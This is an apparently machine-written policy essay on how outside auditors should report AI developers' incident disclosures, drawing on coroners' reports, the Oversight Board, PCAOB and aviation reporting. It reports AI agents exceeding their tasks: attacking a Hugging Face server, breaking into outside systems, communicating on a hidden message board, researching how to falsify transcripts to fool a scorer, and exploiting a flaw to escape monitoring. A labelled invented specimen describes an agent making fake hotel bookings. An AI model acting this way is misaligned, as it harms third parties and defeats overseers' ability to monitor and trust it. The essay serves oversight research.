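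Recipients have 56 days to reply in writing, though coroners can extend the deadline. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* (2026) list what a reply must contain: actions already taken, actions proposed with a timetable, or a clear explanation of why the recipient proposes none. Coroners cannot recommend a particular remedy, because their role is to identify the problem and leave the solution to the recipient.

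This duty is firmer than that of most recipients of an NTSB recommendation, but the follow-up is much weaker. After sending the report, the coroner cannot judge whether the reply is adequate, demand a better one or punish a failure to reply. In *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor*, Durran (2025) defends this on the principle that "coroners are judges, not regulators", but acknowledges that without an enforcement mechanism some replies never come.

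The only penalty for not replying to a coroner's Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) report is public embarrassment. Twice a year the Chief Coroner publishes the names of organisations that have not replied, and the standard form, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *PFD Report Template* (2026), warns recipients about this. The Chief Coroner hoped that a public "badge of dishonour" would be enough to make organisations reply, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), but the firm found two replies that were two years overdue.

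Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) has 25 entries for 2024, seven of which name the Ministry of Justice, the department responsible for policy on coroners. The 2024 list also names Quora, an American question-and-answer website. The later lists are shorter, with 12 reports for the first half of 2025, nine for the second half and three for the first half of 2026. Officials remove an entry when the reply arrives, so the older lists have had longer to shrink. The fall in non-responses is therefore probably real, and naming may have contributed to it.

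### How many coroners' reports get an answer?

Official figures suggest that nearly all recipients reply to coroners' reports. Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, and by September 2025 only 16 of them (about 2%) still had a reply outstanding without an extension. For 2025, Weightmans' *Coroners Are Judges, Not Regulators* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Chief Coroner's latest report, gives 647 reports, 23 of them (nearly 4%) with replies outstanding. The number of reports is slightly uncertain, as *Coroners statistics 2025* gives 654.

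Researchers who looked for the replies online found far fewer of them:

- For deaths involving opioids between 2013 and 2022, Dernie, France and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, found an overall reply rate of 47%. About 36% of replies had arrived early or on time and 11% late, and the remaining 53% were missing.
- For 29 reports on maternal deaths between 2013 and 2023, identified in King’s College London's *Coroners’ advice to prevent future maternal deaths ignored*, 38% had published replies, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Coroners’ advice on maternal deaths in England and Wales routinely ignored*.
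- Across all subjects, 28% of reports had no reply and another 14% had only some of the replies due, according to a Times article of January 2025 summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2025).

Part of the gap comes from what each side counts. The Chief Coroner's staff ask coroners' offices whether a reply has arrived before they name anyone as not having replied. The researchers counted a reply as missing if it was not on the judiciary's website, even if the coroner had received it. Most of the reports they studied also predate the current naming lists. The official figure is the better measure of whether organisations now obey the law. The researchers' figure shows how much the public could learn, which was surprisingly little for most of the past decade.

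Even a complete set of replies would not show that anything had changed. Baker, Norris and colleagues (2023), in *Organisational learning, or organised irresponsibility?*, read 210 replies to reports on deaths linked to mental health. A later review, *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, summarises the three patterns they found. Some organisations sent generic replies that did not address the coroner's concerns. Others cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, or blamed another organisation. The official figures would count all of these as replies.

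A coroner can raise the right concern and still not see it addressed before the next disaster. In 2009, six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, a council tower block in London. The coroner called for better training so that commanders would expect a fire to spread in ways the building was supposed to prevent. Four years after that recommendation, the new training was still under development when fire spread rapidly up Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people, according to Inside Housing's *Fire safety expert calls for joined up approach*. Nobody can know how many people better training would have saved, but a yearly check would have shown that the work was unfinished.

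No central body checks what organisations do about coroners' reports. The Ministry of Justice said in September 2026 that it does not monitor this and has no plans for a national strategy, according to *Publication alone can’t guarantee wider learning from student deaths* (Roberts, 2026). The Department of Health and Social Care tracks reports in its own field and passes their concerns to regulators. English universities have no equivalent, so a lesson from one student's death may never reach another university. AI developers are in a similar position because they are separate companies, and each could repeat a mistake another has already made.

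In *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight studies of coroners' reports on mental health and related deaths. They conclude that coroners are good at diagnosing problems, but that the same concerns return year after year and the reports' effect on deaths is unclear. Georgia Richards, who founded a project at King's College London that tracks the reports, was harsher, telling the Times that very few have led to meaningful change and that media scrutiny, new leadership or a determined family was often the real cause of change.

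### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to remove posts or leave them up. It began accepting cases in October 2020. Its members come from outside the company, and Meta pays for it through an independent trust. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and committed another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back if it dislikes a ruling, though it can decline to give more.

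A published decision by Meta's Oversight Board describes the post, Meta's reasons, the arguments on each side and the board's analysis. It normally doesn't name the users or the board members who sat on the panel. Meta must carry out a ruling on an individual post within seven days unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta doesn't have to follow these recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days (originally 30).

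One of the board's first cases shows each step. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, and five showed uncovered nipples. An automated system removed the post under Meta's nudity rules, although these allowed nudity for this purpose. After the board chose the case, the company (then called Facebook) admitted the mistake, restored the post and argued that nothing was left to decide.

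The board disagreed, because restoring one post would not help other users whose posts the same system had removed. In its decision of 28 January 2021, it overturned the removal and made several recommendations. One was to improve the system's recognition of text in images, so that it would detect words such as "breast cancer". Another was to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals, reverse the mistakes and learn from them.

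Facebook replied on 25 February, within the deadline. It agreed to improve text detection, and an updated system was running on Instagram by July 2021. Meta later told the board that, in one month of early 2023, the change sent thousands of extra posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. This is good evidence that the recommendation had an effect, although it does not show how many of those posts the reviewers kept.

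The recommendation to audit samples was less successful. Meta said it already did this, but the board recorded that Meta had not published information to demonstrate it. Auditors of AI incidents should expect the same answer. A developer that has missed incidents may well reply, perhaps truthfully, that it already samples its transcripts, but outsiders cannot tell whether the sampling works without the sample sizes and error rates.

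The board tracks its recommendations with labels that separate changes confirmed by published information from changes that Meta only reports. Other labels cover progress, refusals and replies that answer a different question from the one the board asked. This is stricter than the NTSB's wording in one respect, because Meta's own word is not enough for the top label. By April 2023 the board had made 191 recommendations. For about two-thirds of them, Meta had carried out the recommendation at least partly or had reported progress. That figure combines finished work with work that had only begun, so the separate labels are much more informative.

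The board also depends on Meta for information, so it can remain unaware of a larger problem even if Meta answers every published recommendation on time. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed the scale of cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. The board then complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about the programme, even though the board had asked about it in an earlier case.

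### The audit regulator's 12-month secret

The PCAOB, the US overseer of accounting firms, uses publicity more selectively. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. The public part of an inspection report names the firm and describes audits in which it lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but identifies the firm's clients only as "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on. The firm has 30 days to comment on a draft, and the board normally publishes the firm's response with the report.

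The second part covers weaknesses in how the firm controls the quality of its work, such as poor training or supervision. By law, the PCAOB must keep these criticisms secret if the firm fixes them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the board can publish them.

This gives the firm a strong reason to finish the work, because promises alone will not keep the criticisms private. In October 2011 the PCAOB published its criticisms of Deloitte's quality control, the first time it had done this to one of the four largest firms. The criticisms came from a report dated May 2008, so for more than three years Deloitte's clients and their investors had not known what the inspectors thought was wrong, and they would never have found out if Deloitte had satisfied the board in time.

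For an AI developer, a similar rule could work well for weaknesses that an attacker or a misbehaving agent might exploit, such as a gap in monitoring. It would be much harder to defend for incidents missing from the developer's reports, because people whose systems an agent has broken into need to know soon, and a year's delay would protect only the developer.

PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these rates do not represent all audits, and a change in selection could change the rates by itself. Firms can also distort the results if they learn which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and some used them to improve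 the files beforehand. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI auditor should keep its samples secret so that the companies it audits cannot prepare their records in the same way.

### Errors in secret surveillance

The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees how intelligence agencies, police forces and other public bodies use powers such as phone tapping. Most of the evidence is secret, and people under surveillance usually don't know they are being watched. The Commissioner therefore depends heavily on inspections and on public bodies reporting their own errors.

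Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a public authority must report every relevant error it becomes aware of. Under the official codes of practice, it must do so within ten working days of establishing that an error occurred, unless it agrees otherwise with the Commissioner. The full report must cover the cause and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. Inspectors also make recommendations and can check on the next visit what the authority did about them.

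The Commissioner's annual report includes anonymised accounts of serious errors. A typical account might describe how a police force mistyped an internet address or confused two time zones, obtained the wrong subscriber's details and searched an innocent family's home. The accounts include the type of mistake and its consequences, but usually omit names and places. Another force can still recognise the danger and check its own procedures, but a journalist would struggle to find the family or hold anyone responsible.

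Under the Act, an error is "serious" only if it caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned, and a breach of human rights isn't enough by itself. If an error is serious and disclosure is in the public interest, the Commissioner must tell the victim, who can then take the case to a special tribunal. The annual report must give the number of errors, how many were serious and how many people the Commissioner informed, so readers can see how often the threshold kept victims from finding out.

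The prime minister publishes the annual report and, after consulting the Commissioner, can remove passages for reasons such as national security. A statement to Parliament must disclose whether anything was removed, which prevents secret redaction but doesn't show whether the missing passages matter.

This system's greatest weakness became visible in February 2019, when MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, told the Commissioner that it had problems with how it stored and deleted surveillance data. The tribunal later found that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014, when its staff already knew of serious risks. The overseers had not known for most of that time. Once they knew, they had leverage because judges in the Commissioner's office must approve most surveillance warrants. The Commissioner made MI5's improvements a factor in approving new warrants, whereas auditors of AI developers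 currently have no power to withhold permission for anything.

### Reports without names

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about their approach to the airport. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The accident helped to persuade the US government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts of near misses and other safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The FAA pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. It now receives about 100,000 reports a year. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes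 for different groups of aviation workers.

NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the reporter to ask questions. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove other identifying details before the account enters a public database. A monthly newsletter, *Callback*, reprints some of the accounts. For urgent hazards, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or another organisation that can act. NASA cannot order anyone to fix the problem, and the recipient has no legal duty to reply.

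Reporters receive limited protection. If the FAA finds out about a violation from another source, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident
- it did not reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the person in violation within the previous five years
- the person can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it

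The FAA can still record that a violation took place. Reports of accidents and crimes receive no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

This arrangement encourages great candour but provides almost no accountability, because once NASA has returned the name, nobody can ask a year later whether the airline changed its procedure. NASA also warns that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common it is, since people choose what to report. An auditor could therefore use such a system to learn what kinds of incident to look for, but not to measure how complete the reporting is.

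Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone who had read the news would recognize OpenAI in a summary of "an attack on a software platform by about 700 agents". Removing names might still protect the engineer who reported the attack, who probably needs protection more than the company does.

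### The six systems compared

| | What a case summary contains | Who is named | Who must respond, and when | If they do not | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National Transportation Safety Board** | Facts, analysis, probable cause, recommendations | Companies and agencies; rarely individuals | Recipients should reply in 90 days, or 30 if urgent; only the Department of Transportation has a legal duty | A public "unacceptable" or "no response" label | 82% of recommendations implemented by the end of 2006 |
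| **Coroners in England and Wales** | The death and the coroner's concerns | The person who died, the coroner and the recipients | Every recipient, in 56 days | The Chief Coroner may name them online | Replies outstanding on 23 of 647 reports from 2025; effect on deaths unclear |
| **Meta's Oversight Board** | The post, both sides' arguments, the ruling, recommendations | Meta; normally not the user | Meta, in 7 days for a ruling and 60 for recommendations | Public criticism | About two-thirds of 191 recommendations carried out at least partly, or in progress, by April 2023 |
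| **PCAOB** | Deficiencies in the audits inspected | The audit firm, but not its clients | The firm may comment in 30 days and has 12 months to fix its quality control | The board can publish the secret criticisms | Serious deficiencies in 39% of inspected audits in 2024, down from 46% |
| **Investigatory Powers Commissioner** | Type of error, cause and consequences | Usually only the type of authority | The authority reports its own error within 10 working days of establishing it | Criticism, and closer scrutiny of new warrants | Yearly counts of errors, which outsiders cannot check |
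| **Aviation Safety Reporting System** | The reporter's account without identifying details | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | About 100,000 reports a year; no measure of the changes made |

The results in the last column cannot be used to rank the six systems, because they measure different things, such as the number of recommendations, replies or bad audits. Organisations were also not randomly assigned to different oversight bodies. But the cases do suggest why some replies lead to change and others do not.

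### What makes a reply worth having?

When a report is addressed to several organisations, each can easily leave the reply to the others. One coroner's report from September 2025 went to at least five organisations, including a government department and two medical colleges, and was later listed as unanswered. Organisations may also be less likely to reply when the problem is less clearly theirs. In *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of coroners' reports, NHS bodies had replied to 51% of the reports they received, government bodies to 29% and professional bodies to 19%. The last two groups were small, and some of their replies may not have reached the website. Still, an AI auditor would do well to address each finding to one company and ask it to name the executive responsible.

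Of the deadlines in the table that apply to recommendations or concerns, only the PCAOB's is more than a deadline for replying. It gives the recipient 12 months to fix the problem, which makes it more effective. A recipient can meet a 56-day deadline for replying with a letter that promises a review. Coroners and the NTSB also ask for a timetable, but only the NTSB routinely checks whether the recipient has kept to it.

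**Publication of both sides.** Publishing the reply next to the finding lets outsiders notice when a company has answered a different question, and it protects the company if the auditor is wrong. The NTSB uses the label "Reconsidered" to record publicly that a recipient's objection persuaded it. By contrast, the Chief Coroner may decline to publish replies that try to challenge a coroner's decision, under the 2026 policy described in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. There are good reasons to stop a reply from becoming an appeal against a judge, but they don't apply to an AI auditor, which should publish the disagreement.

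Coroners' reports are published and have a named respondent and a deadline, but the same concerns keep returning, and nobody is responsible for checking later whether anything changed. The NTSB is an imperfect comparison because the recipients of its recommendations include regulators that can change the rules for a whole industry. Its recommendations are also easier to check because they describe a remedy, such as "install this alarm", while a coroner may raise a concern with no clear end point, such as "poor communication between teams".

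Suppose an auditor finds that a developer missed several incidents because its search left out one set of test sessions. The developer could reply publicly and on time that it "takes incident detection seriously and has strengthened its processes", but the auditor could not check that claim. A better reply would say that a named executive will add all test sessions to the search by 1 March and give the auditor a count of sessions run and sessions searched. The auditor could then compare the two numbers in an afternoon.

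The NTSB's yearly updates would be too slow for AI companies. The board also uses the label "Closed – No Longer Applicable" when circumstances have made a recommendation irrelevant, for example because a company has gone out of business. An AI developer could claim this label whenever it retired the model involved in an incident, but the auditor should keep the finding open if the next model runs under the same faulty monitoring.

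## What should an auditor of AI incident reporting publish?

The public could learn nothing from an outside audit. Companies that signed the White House Accord don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS, and Illinois will require only a "high-level summary". Longer reports would not necessarily help. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", which Ball (2026) discusses in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. A useful audit report would let an outsider judge how many incidents the company missed and how far to trust the auditor's answer.

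### What each part of the report is for

The auditor should begin with scope and access, because they determine how far readers can rely on a finding such as "we found no unreported incidents". For example, METR's current agreement with Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. All three exclusions are defensible, but the one for privileged information could seriously weaken an audit of incident reporting. If a company's lawyers run its incident reviews, the frankest account of why the company closed a case may be privileged. The auditor should state that it could not open those files and roughly how many there were.

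Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. An auditor who tested a monitoring system would therefore write that the result expires if the company replaces that system.

The auditor should next publish how many events staff logged, how many they judged reportable and how many they reported. If a company logged 5,000 events and reported 30, it made thousands of decisions that an auditor can check. If it logged 31 and reported 30, its systems may be excellent, or its engineers may log only what they already intend to report. Monthly figures would be better than a yearly total. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal repeated a remark that Time attributed to an OpenAI employee: "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Monthly figures would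 have shown outsiders whether the Hugging Face attack was a sudden change or the latest in a series.

For the sample of closed cases, the auditor should publish the error rate, the sample size, the number of wrong decisions and the range in which the true error rate could lie. If the auditor finds 3 mistakes in 150 cases, the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%. With 30 mistakes in 1,500 cases, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.8%. It also helps to know how often two reviewers disagreed about a case, since frequent disagreement suggests that the criteria are vague.

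Measuring delays requires more dates than companies usually give. Hoefer counts at least three clocks in the case of the false police tip in Philadelphia, and the Hugging Face attack has even more. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that OpenAI's agents had been using an internal message board since 12 May and that the company did not erase it until early July. OpenAI says it first saw an agent using a message board around 26 May. If this was the same board, OpenAI took about two weeks to notice it and then more than a month to erase it. An auditor should publish the dates of the event, the first warning, the decision that it was an incident, the report and the fix. If a company had to give only a "detection date", it could choose whichever of the middle dates made it look faster.

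Case summaries should describe the agent's instructions, what it did and who noticed, so that readers can check the auditor's judgement on whether the event was reportable. They should also disclose whether the company has told the people affected. PYMNTS reports that some organisations never noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into their systems, so they may depend entirely on the developer to tell them.

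The auditor should publish the company's response directly below each finding, a practice supported by the experience of older oversight bodies. The auditor should also label each fix as promised, reported as done by the company, or verified by the auditor. Without these labels, readers could easily mistake the company's account of its repairs for the auditor's.

Finally, an auditor should publish a redaction statement so that readers can judge whether they can still rely on the conclusions. METR's statement on the Hugging Face attack was reassuring, but the one accompanying its autumn report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was much less so: "Some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted." thezvi, who quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.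 The statement at least lets readers know that they have to take part of METR's reasoning on trust.

### Who controls the text?

Anthropic's Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both companies privately wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one source. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind already in use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's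 consent.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

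The sources are anonymous, but the replies contain significant admissions. A right to approve a new evaluator's report is editorial control, whatever the reason for it. OpenAI's denial does not rule out extensive redaction, and its "standard practice" did not apply to that summer's pilot of embedded evaluation, in which the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The pilot did, however, take place before OpenAI's September promise.

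Anthropic published clearer terms on 15 October, which sort evaluators into tiers. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. Third-tier evaluators, so far only METR, also get access similar to an employee's.

| Level of control | What the company can do | What a reader can infer | Example |
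|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact-checking only** | Point out errors, which the auditor may or may not accept | The auditor chose the wording and the omissions | Amodei's September promise, taken literally |
| **Disclosed redaction** | Remove agreed kinds of information, while the auditor reveals that it did so | Something is missing, and the auditor has explained whether it matters | METR at Anthropic; Apollo at OpenAI |
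| **Approval of the whole report** | Block or change anything | The company was willing to see this version published | Anthropic's first tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio |

Fact-checking already addresses the best argument for approval, which is that a newcomer may misunderstand an unfamiliar system and publish something false. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. Approval also has a drawback that the other two levels avoid, because outsiders can't tell a report that the company blocked from one that nobody wrote. And if evaluators must earn the right to publish freely, they have a reason to make their first few reports agreeable.

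Disclosed redaction is probably the most openness that developers will accept for technical material, and auditors can still publish blunt findings under it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can make limited redactions in areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR had already criticized the company in May, when its reviewers wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

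An auditor can give the company less control over some parts of a report than others. Counts, dates and error rates reveal little that an attacker or a rival could use, so the company should be able to correct but not remove them. Redaction could then be limited to descriptions of how systems work. The contract should list the permitted grounds for redaction and give the company a deadline, perhaps two weeks, after which the auditor publishes.

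None of these rules would stop a company from influencing how a report presents its findings. In the Hugging Face review, METR also edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of those edits probably improved it. An auditor could file a dated draft with the regulator before the company sees it. The regulator could then compare the draft with the final report and ask why any findings had been softened, for example from "serious failure" to "area for improvement".

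### When is secrecy justified?

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details out of a public report, but most of those reasons justify omitting a paragraph or delaying it for a few months, rather than hiding the incident.

An auditor should wait a short time before publishing details of a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA. Publishing instructions for it that week would have been reckless. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an auditor could use a similar limit. The delay should end on a fixed date, because a company has less reason to finish the repair if publication waits for it. The delay should cover only the flaw, since the date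 of the incident, how long the company took to report it and the harm it caused are of no use to an attacker.

Some technical details remain dangerous after a repair, such as working attack code that could be used against another company, or anything that would help someone make a biological weapon. Delaying publication does little to reduce the danger, so these details belong in an annex that only the authorities receive. Readers can usually understand how serious an incident was without them. For example, METR explains that in the Hugging Face attack, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made the server share unrelated data. This shows the severity of the attack without giving nearly enough detail to repeat it.

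Descriptions of monitoring systems also belong in the annex, because future AI agents may read audit reports. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had read the published paper on the test they were taking. They wrongly concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and many of them began researching how to falsify those transcripts. An auditor can publish the share of planted events that the monitors caught without explaining how the monitors work.

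A restricted annex gives thieves a new target. METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but the auditor should still put as little in the annex as possible and let officials read the most sensitive parts at the developer's office.

Personal data is the easiest problem to solve, because the auditor can remove the names of customers, bystanders and junior staff with almost no loss to the summary. In a case involving few people, a job title or street name might still identify someone, so these may need removing too. But privacy is no reason to keep an incident from the person it affected. The company should tell that person about it before they can read an anonymous version in a report.

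Trade secrets are harder to handle, because one of Reuters' sources said that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. An audit of incident reporting needs much less of this material than an assessment of how fast a company's research is moving. If a developer objects that the number of agent runs reveals how much computing it uses, the auditor could round the number or publish only the rate of incidents per million runs. If the secret is part of the finding, it can go in the annex, with a date after which the auditor will publish it. Models become obsolete quickly, so a year will often be long enough. The risk of secrets reaching a competitor calls for controls on who does the audit as well as on what they publish.

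Fear of lawsuits is the only concern that neither delay nor an annex can remove, because a plaintiff can wait a year and a court may order a company to hand over an annex. California's suit against OpenAI shows that this fear is reasonable. It also shows that withholding incident data protects companies less than they might hope, because the suit relies on a count of incidents that OpenAI had never published.

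A legal safe harbour, which protects people who meet stated conditions, would deal with the problem more directly. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of civil suits but lets lawyers use its investigators' factual reports, and the same division would work for AI. Courts could not treat the auditor's opinions, or an engineer's candid answer to the auditor, as evidence against the developer. Anyone with a claim could still use the transcripts and server logs to prove what happened to them.

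Legislators could also waive the penalty for failing to report an incident if the company finds the omission itself, reports it promptly, keeps the evidence and tells the victims. The waiver should not cover the incident itself, or a developer could avoid responsibility for an attack by reporting it. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices, but warn against creating a gap in liability. Auditors need this protection, especially if a company could sue them for breach of confidence over a finding it disliked.

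### Eighty reports or eight?

A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. Anthropic's total rose in October because the company widened its search, but a reader who saw only the total could easily have thought its models had become worse.

Raw counts already appear in politics and the courts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their assigned tasks, deceived their operators or both, according to secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Comparing the two counts isn't useful because they come from different searches with different definitions.

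The three companies in this table are invented. All have the same underlying rate of two reportable incidents per million agent runs.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent runs in the year** | 50 million | 50 million | 5 million |
| **Reportable incidents that happened** | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| **Noticed by the company** | 90 | 12 | 9 |
| **Judged reportable** | 84 | 9 | 8 |
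| **Reported** | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| **Completeness** | 80% | 8% | 80% |

Company A's and Company B's agents misbehaved equally often, but A missed 20 incidents while B overlooked or kept quiet about 92, so a headline would make A look ten times as dangerous as B. Company C reported most of its incidents and B reported hardly any, yet the two would look identical. If customers or prosecutors punished A for its 80 reports, A could improve its position next year by searching fewer transcripts.

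An auditor cannot observe how many incidents happened, so it would have to estimate completeness, often with a wide margin of error. But even a rough test would distinguish A from B. If the auditor planted 50 realistic events at each company and the monitors caught 45 at A and 6 at B, luck would not plausibly explain the difference.

I think auditors should publish the counts rather than withhold them for fear that newspapers will print them without the context. The figure of 80 for OpenAI became public anyway, with no information about how hard the company had searched or how serious most of the cases were. An auditor can make the count harder to misuse by putting it in the same sentence as the completeness estimate and the number of runs searched. The auditor should also break the count down by severity, so that 79 unwanted web forms and one attack on another company don't look like 80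 attacks.

### A specimen page

The companies, people, events and figures on this page are all invented. A real report would have one such page for each main finding.

> **INVENTED SPECIMEN: Alder Audit's report on incident reporting at Tarn Labs, January to June 2027. Published 15 November 2027.**
>
> **Scope and access.** We examined agents in training, testing and internal use, but not agents run by customers. We had read access to all logs and closed cases. Tarn's lawyers withheld two privileged files.
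>
> **Numbers.** Tarn ran 50 million agent tasks. Staff logged 2,400 events, judged 62 reportable and reported 60. Tarn's monitors caught 36 of the 50 events we planted (72%; 95% range 58% to 83%). The median delay was 9 days from event to detection and 6 days from detection to report.
>
> **Finding 1: Staff closed reportable incidents as "configuration errors".** We re-judged a random 150 of the 2,338 cases closed as not reportable and found 3 mistakes (2%). This suggests about 47 unreported incidents among the closed cases (95% range roughly 10 to 130). Staff had labelled all three "configuration error" without checking whether the agent had contacted an outside system.
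>
> **Case summary.** On 3 March, Tarn told an agent to compare hotel prices without booking anything. One small hotel showed its final price only after a booking, so the agent made 14 reservations under invented names. An engineer noticed on 5 March, corrected the test and closed the case. The hotel turned away guests on two nights. Tarn told the hotel on 20 July, after we raised the case and 137 days after the engineer noticed.
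>
> **Tarn's response (8 October).** "We accept the finding but dispute one of the three cases, in which an agent posted a question on a public forum. Since 1 October, staff must attach a list of outside sites contacted before closing a case as a configuration error. Our head of agent safety will have all 412 earlier cases with that label re-examined by 15 December."
>
> **Our reply.** We still count the forum post, because the agent's instructions allowed it only to read. Without that case, our best estimate would fall from 47 to about 31.
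>
> **Status of fixes.** We have partly verified the new closing rule. We checked 20 cases closed in October, and 19 had the list. Tarn has promised to re-examine the old cases, but we have not verified that it has done so. We will publish an update by 31 January 2028.
>
> **Redaction statement.** Tarn asked for three redactions. We agreed to remove the engineer's name. We also removed a description of how the agent got past a block on submitting forms, because one older test system still has the flaw. We will publish that description on 15 January 2028, whether or not Tarn has fixed the flaw. We refused to remove the 137-day delay, which Tarn called commercially sensitive. At the hotel's request, we left out its name. None of the missing information affects our conclusions. The state regulator has the full report and the draft we wrote before Tarn commented.

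## How does an audit change when the developer has commercial rivals?

A business customer that reads about an AI developer's unreported incidents can move its work to a competitor, sometimes within days. Investors can move too, and they have a lot at stake because AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, according to Reuters. Both groups may punish the company that disclosed the most rather than the one with the most incidents.

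### What candour costs

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that no outsider knows about. If it reports the incident, it expects to lose $50 million of business to rivals that have disclosed less. (This figure is invented.) If it hides the incident, it keeps the business but risks a penalty. A company that cared only about money would report the incident only if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding

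If a company protects $50 million by hiding an incident and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.2) to deter it. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which makes the expected fine $200,000. Even if detection were certain, the company would pay $1 million to protect $50 million. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches $250 million only for a company with turnover above about $8.3 billion.

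This simple model assumes that a company keeps the $50 million after getting caught. If the customers leave once the truth comes out, the company gains from hiding an incident only when nobody finds out, and the penalty needed to deter this falls to the gain × (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the company keeps the gain | Penalty needed if discovery wipes out the gain |
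|---|---|---|
| **10%** | $500 million | $450 million |
| **20%** | $250 million | $200 million |
| **50%** | $100 million | $50 million |
| **80%** | $62.5 million | $12.5 million |

Better audits can therefore reduce the need for larger fines. If an auditor raised the chance of detection from 20% to 80%, the necessary penalty would fall by three-quarters in the middle column and by 94% in the last. But SB 53's $1 million penalty would still be too small. Even on the more hopeful assumption, it would be enough only if the chance of detection were above 98%.

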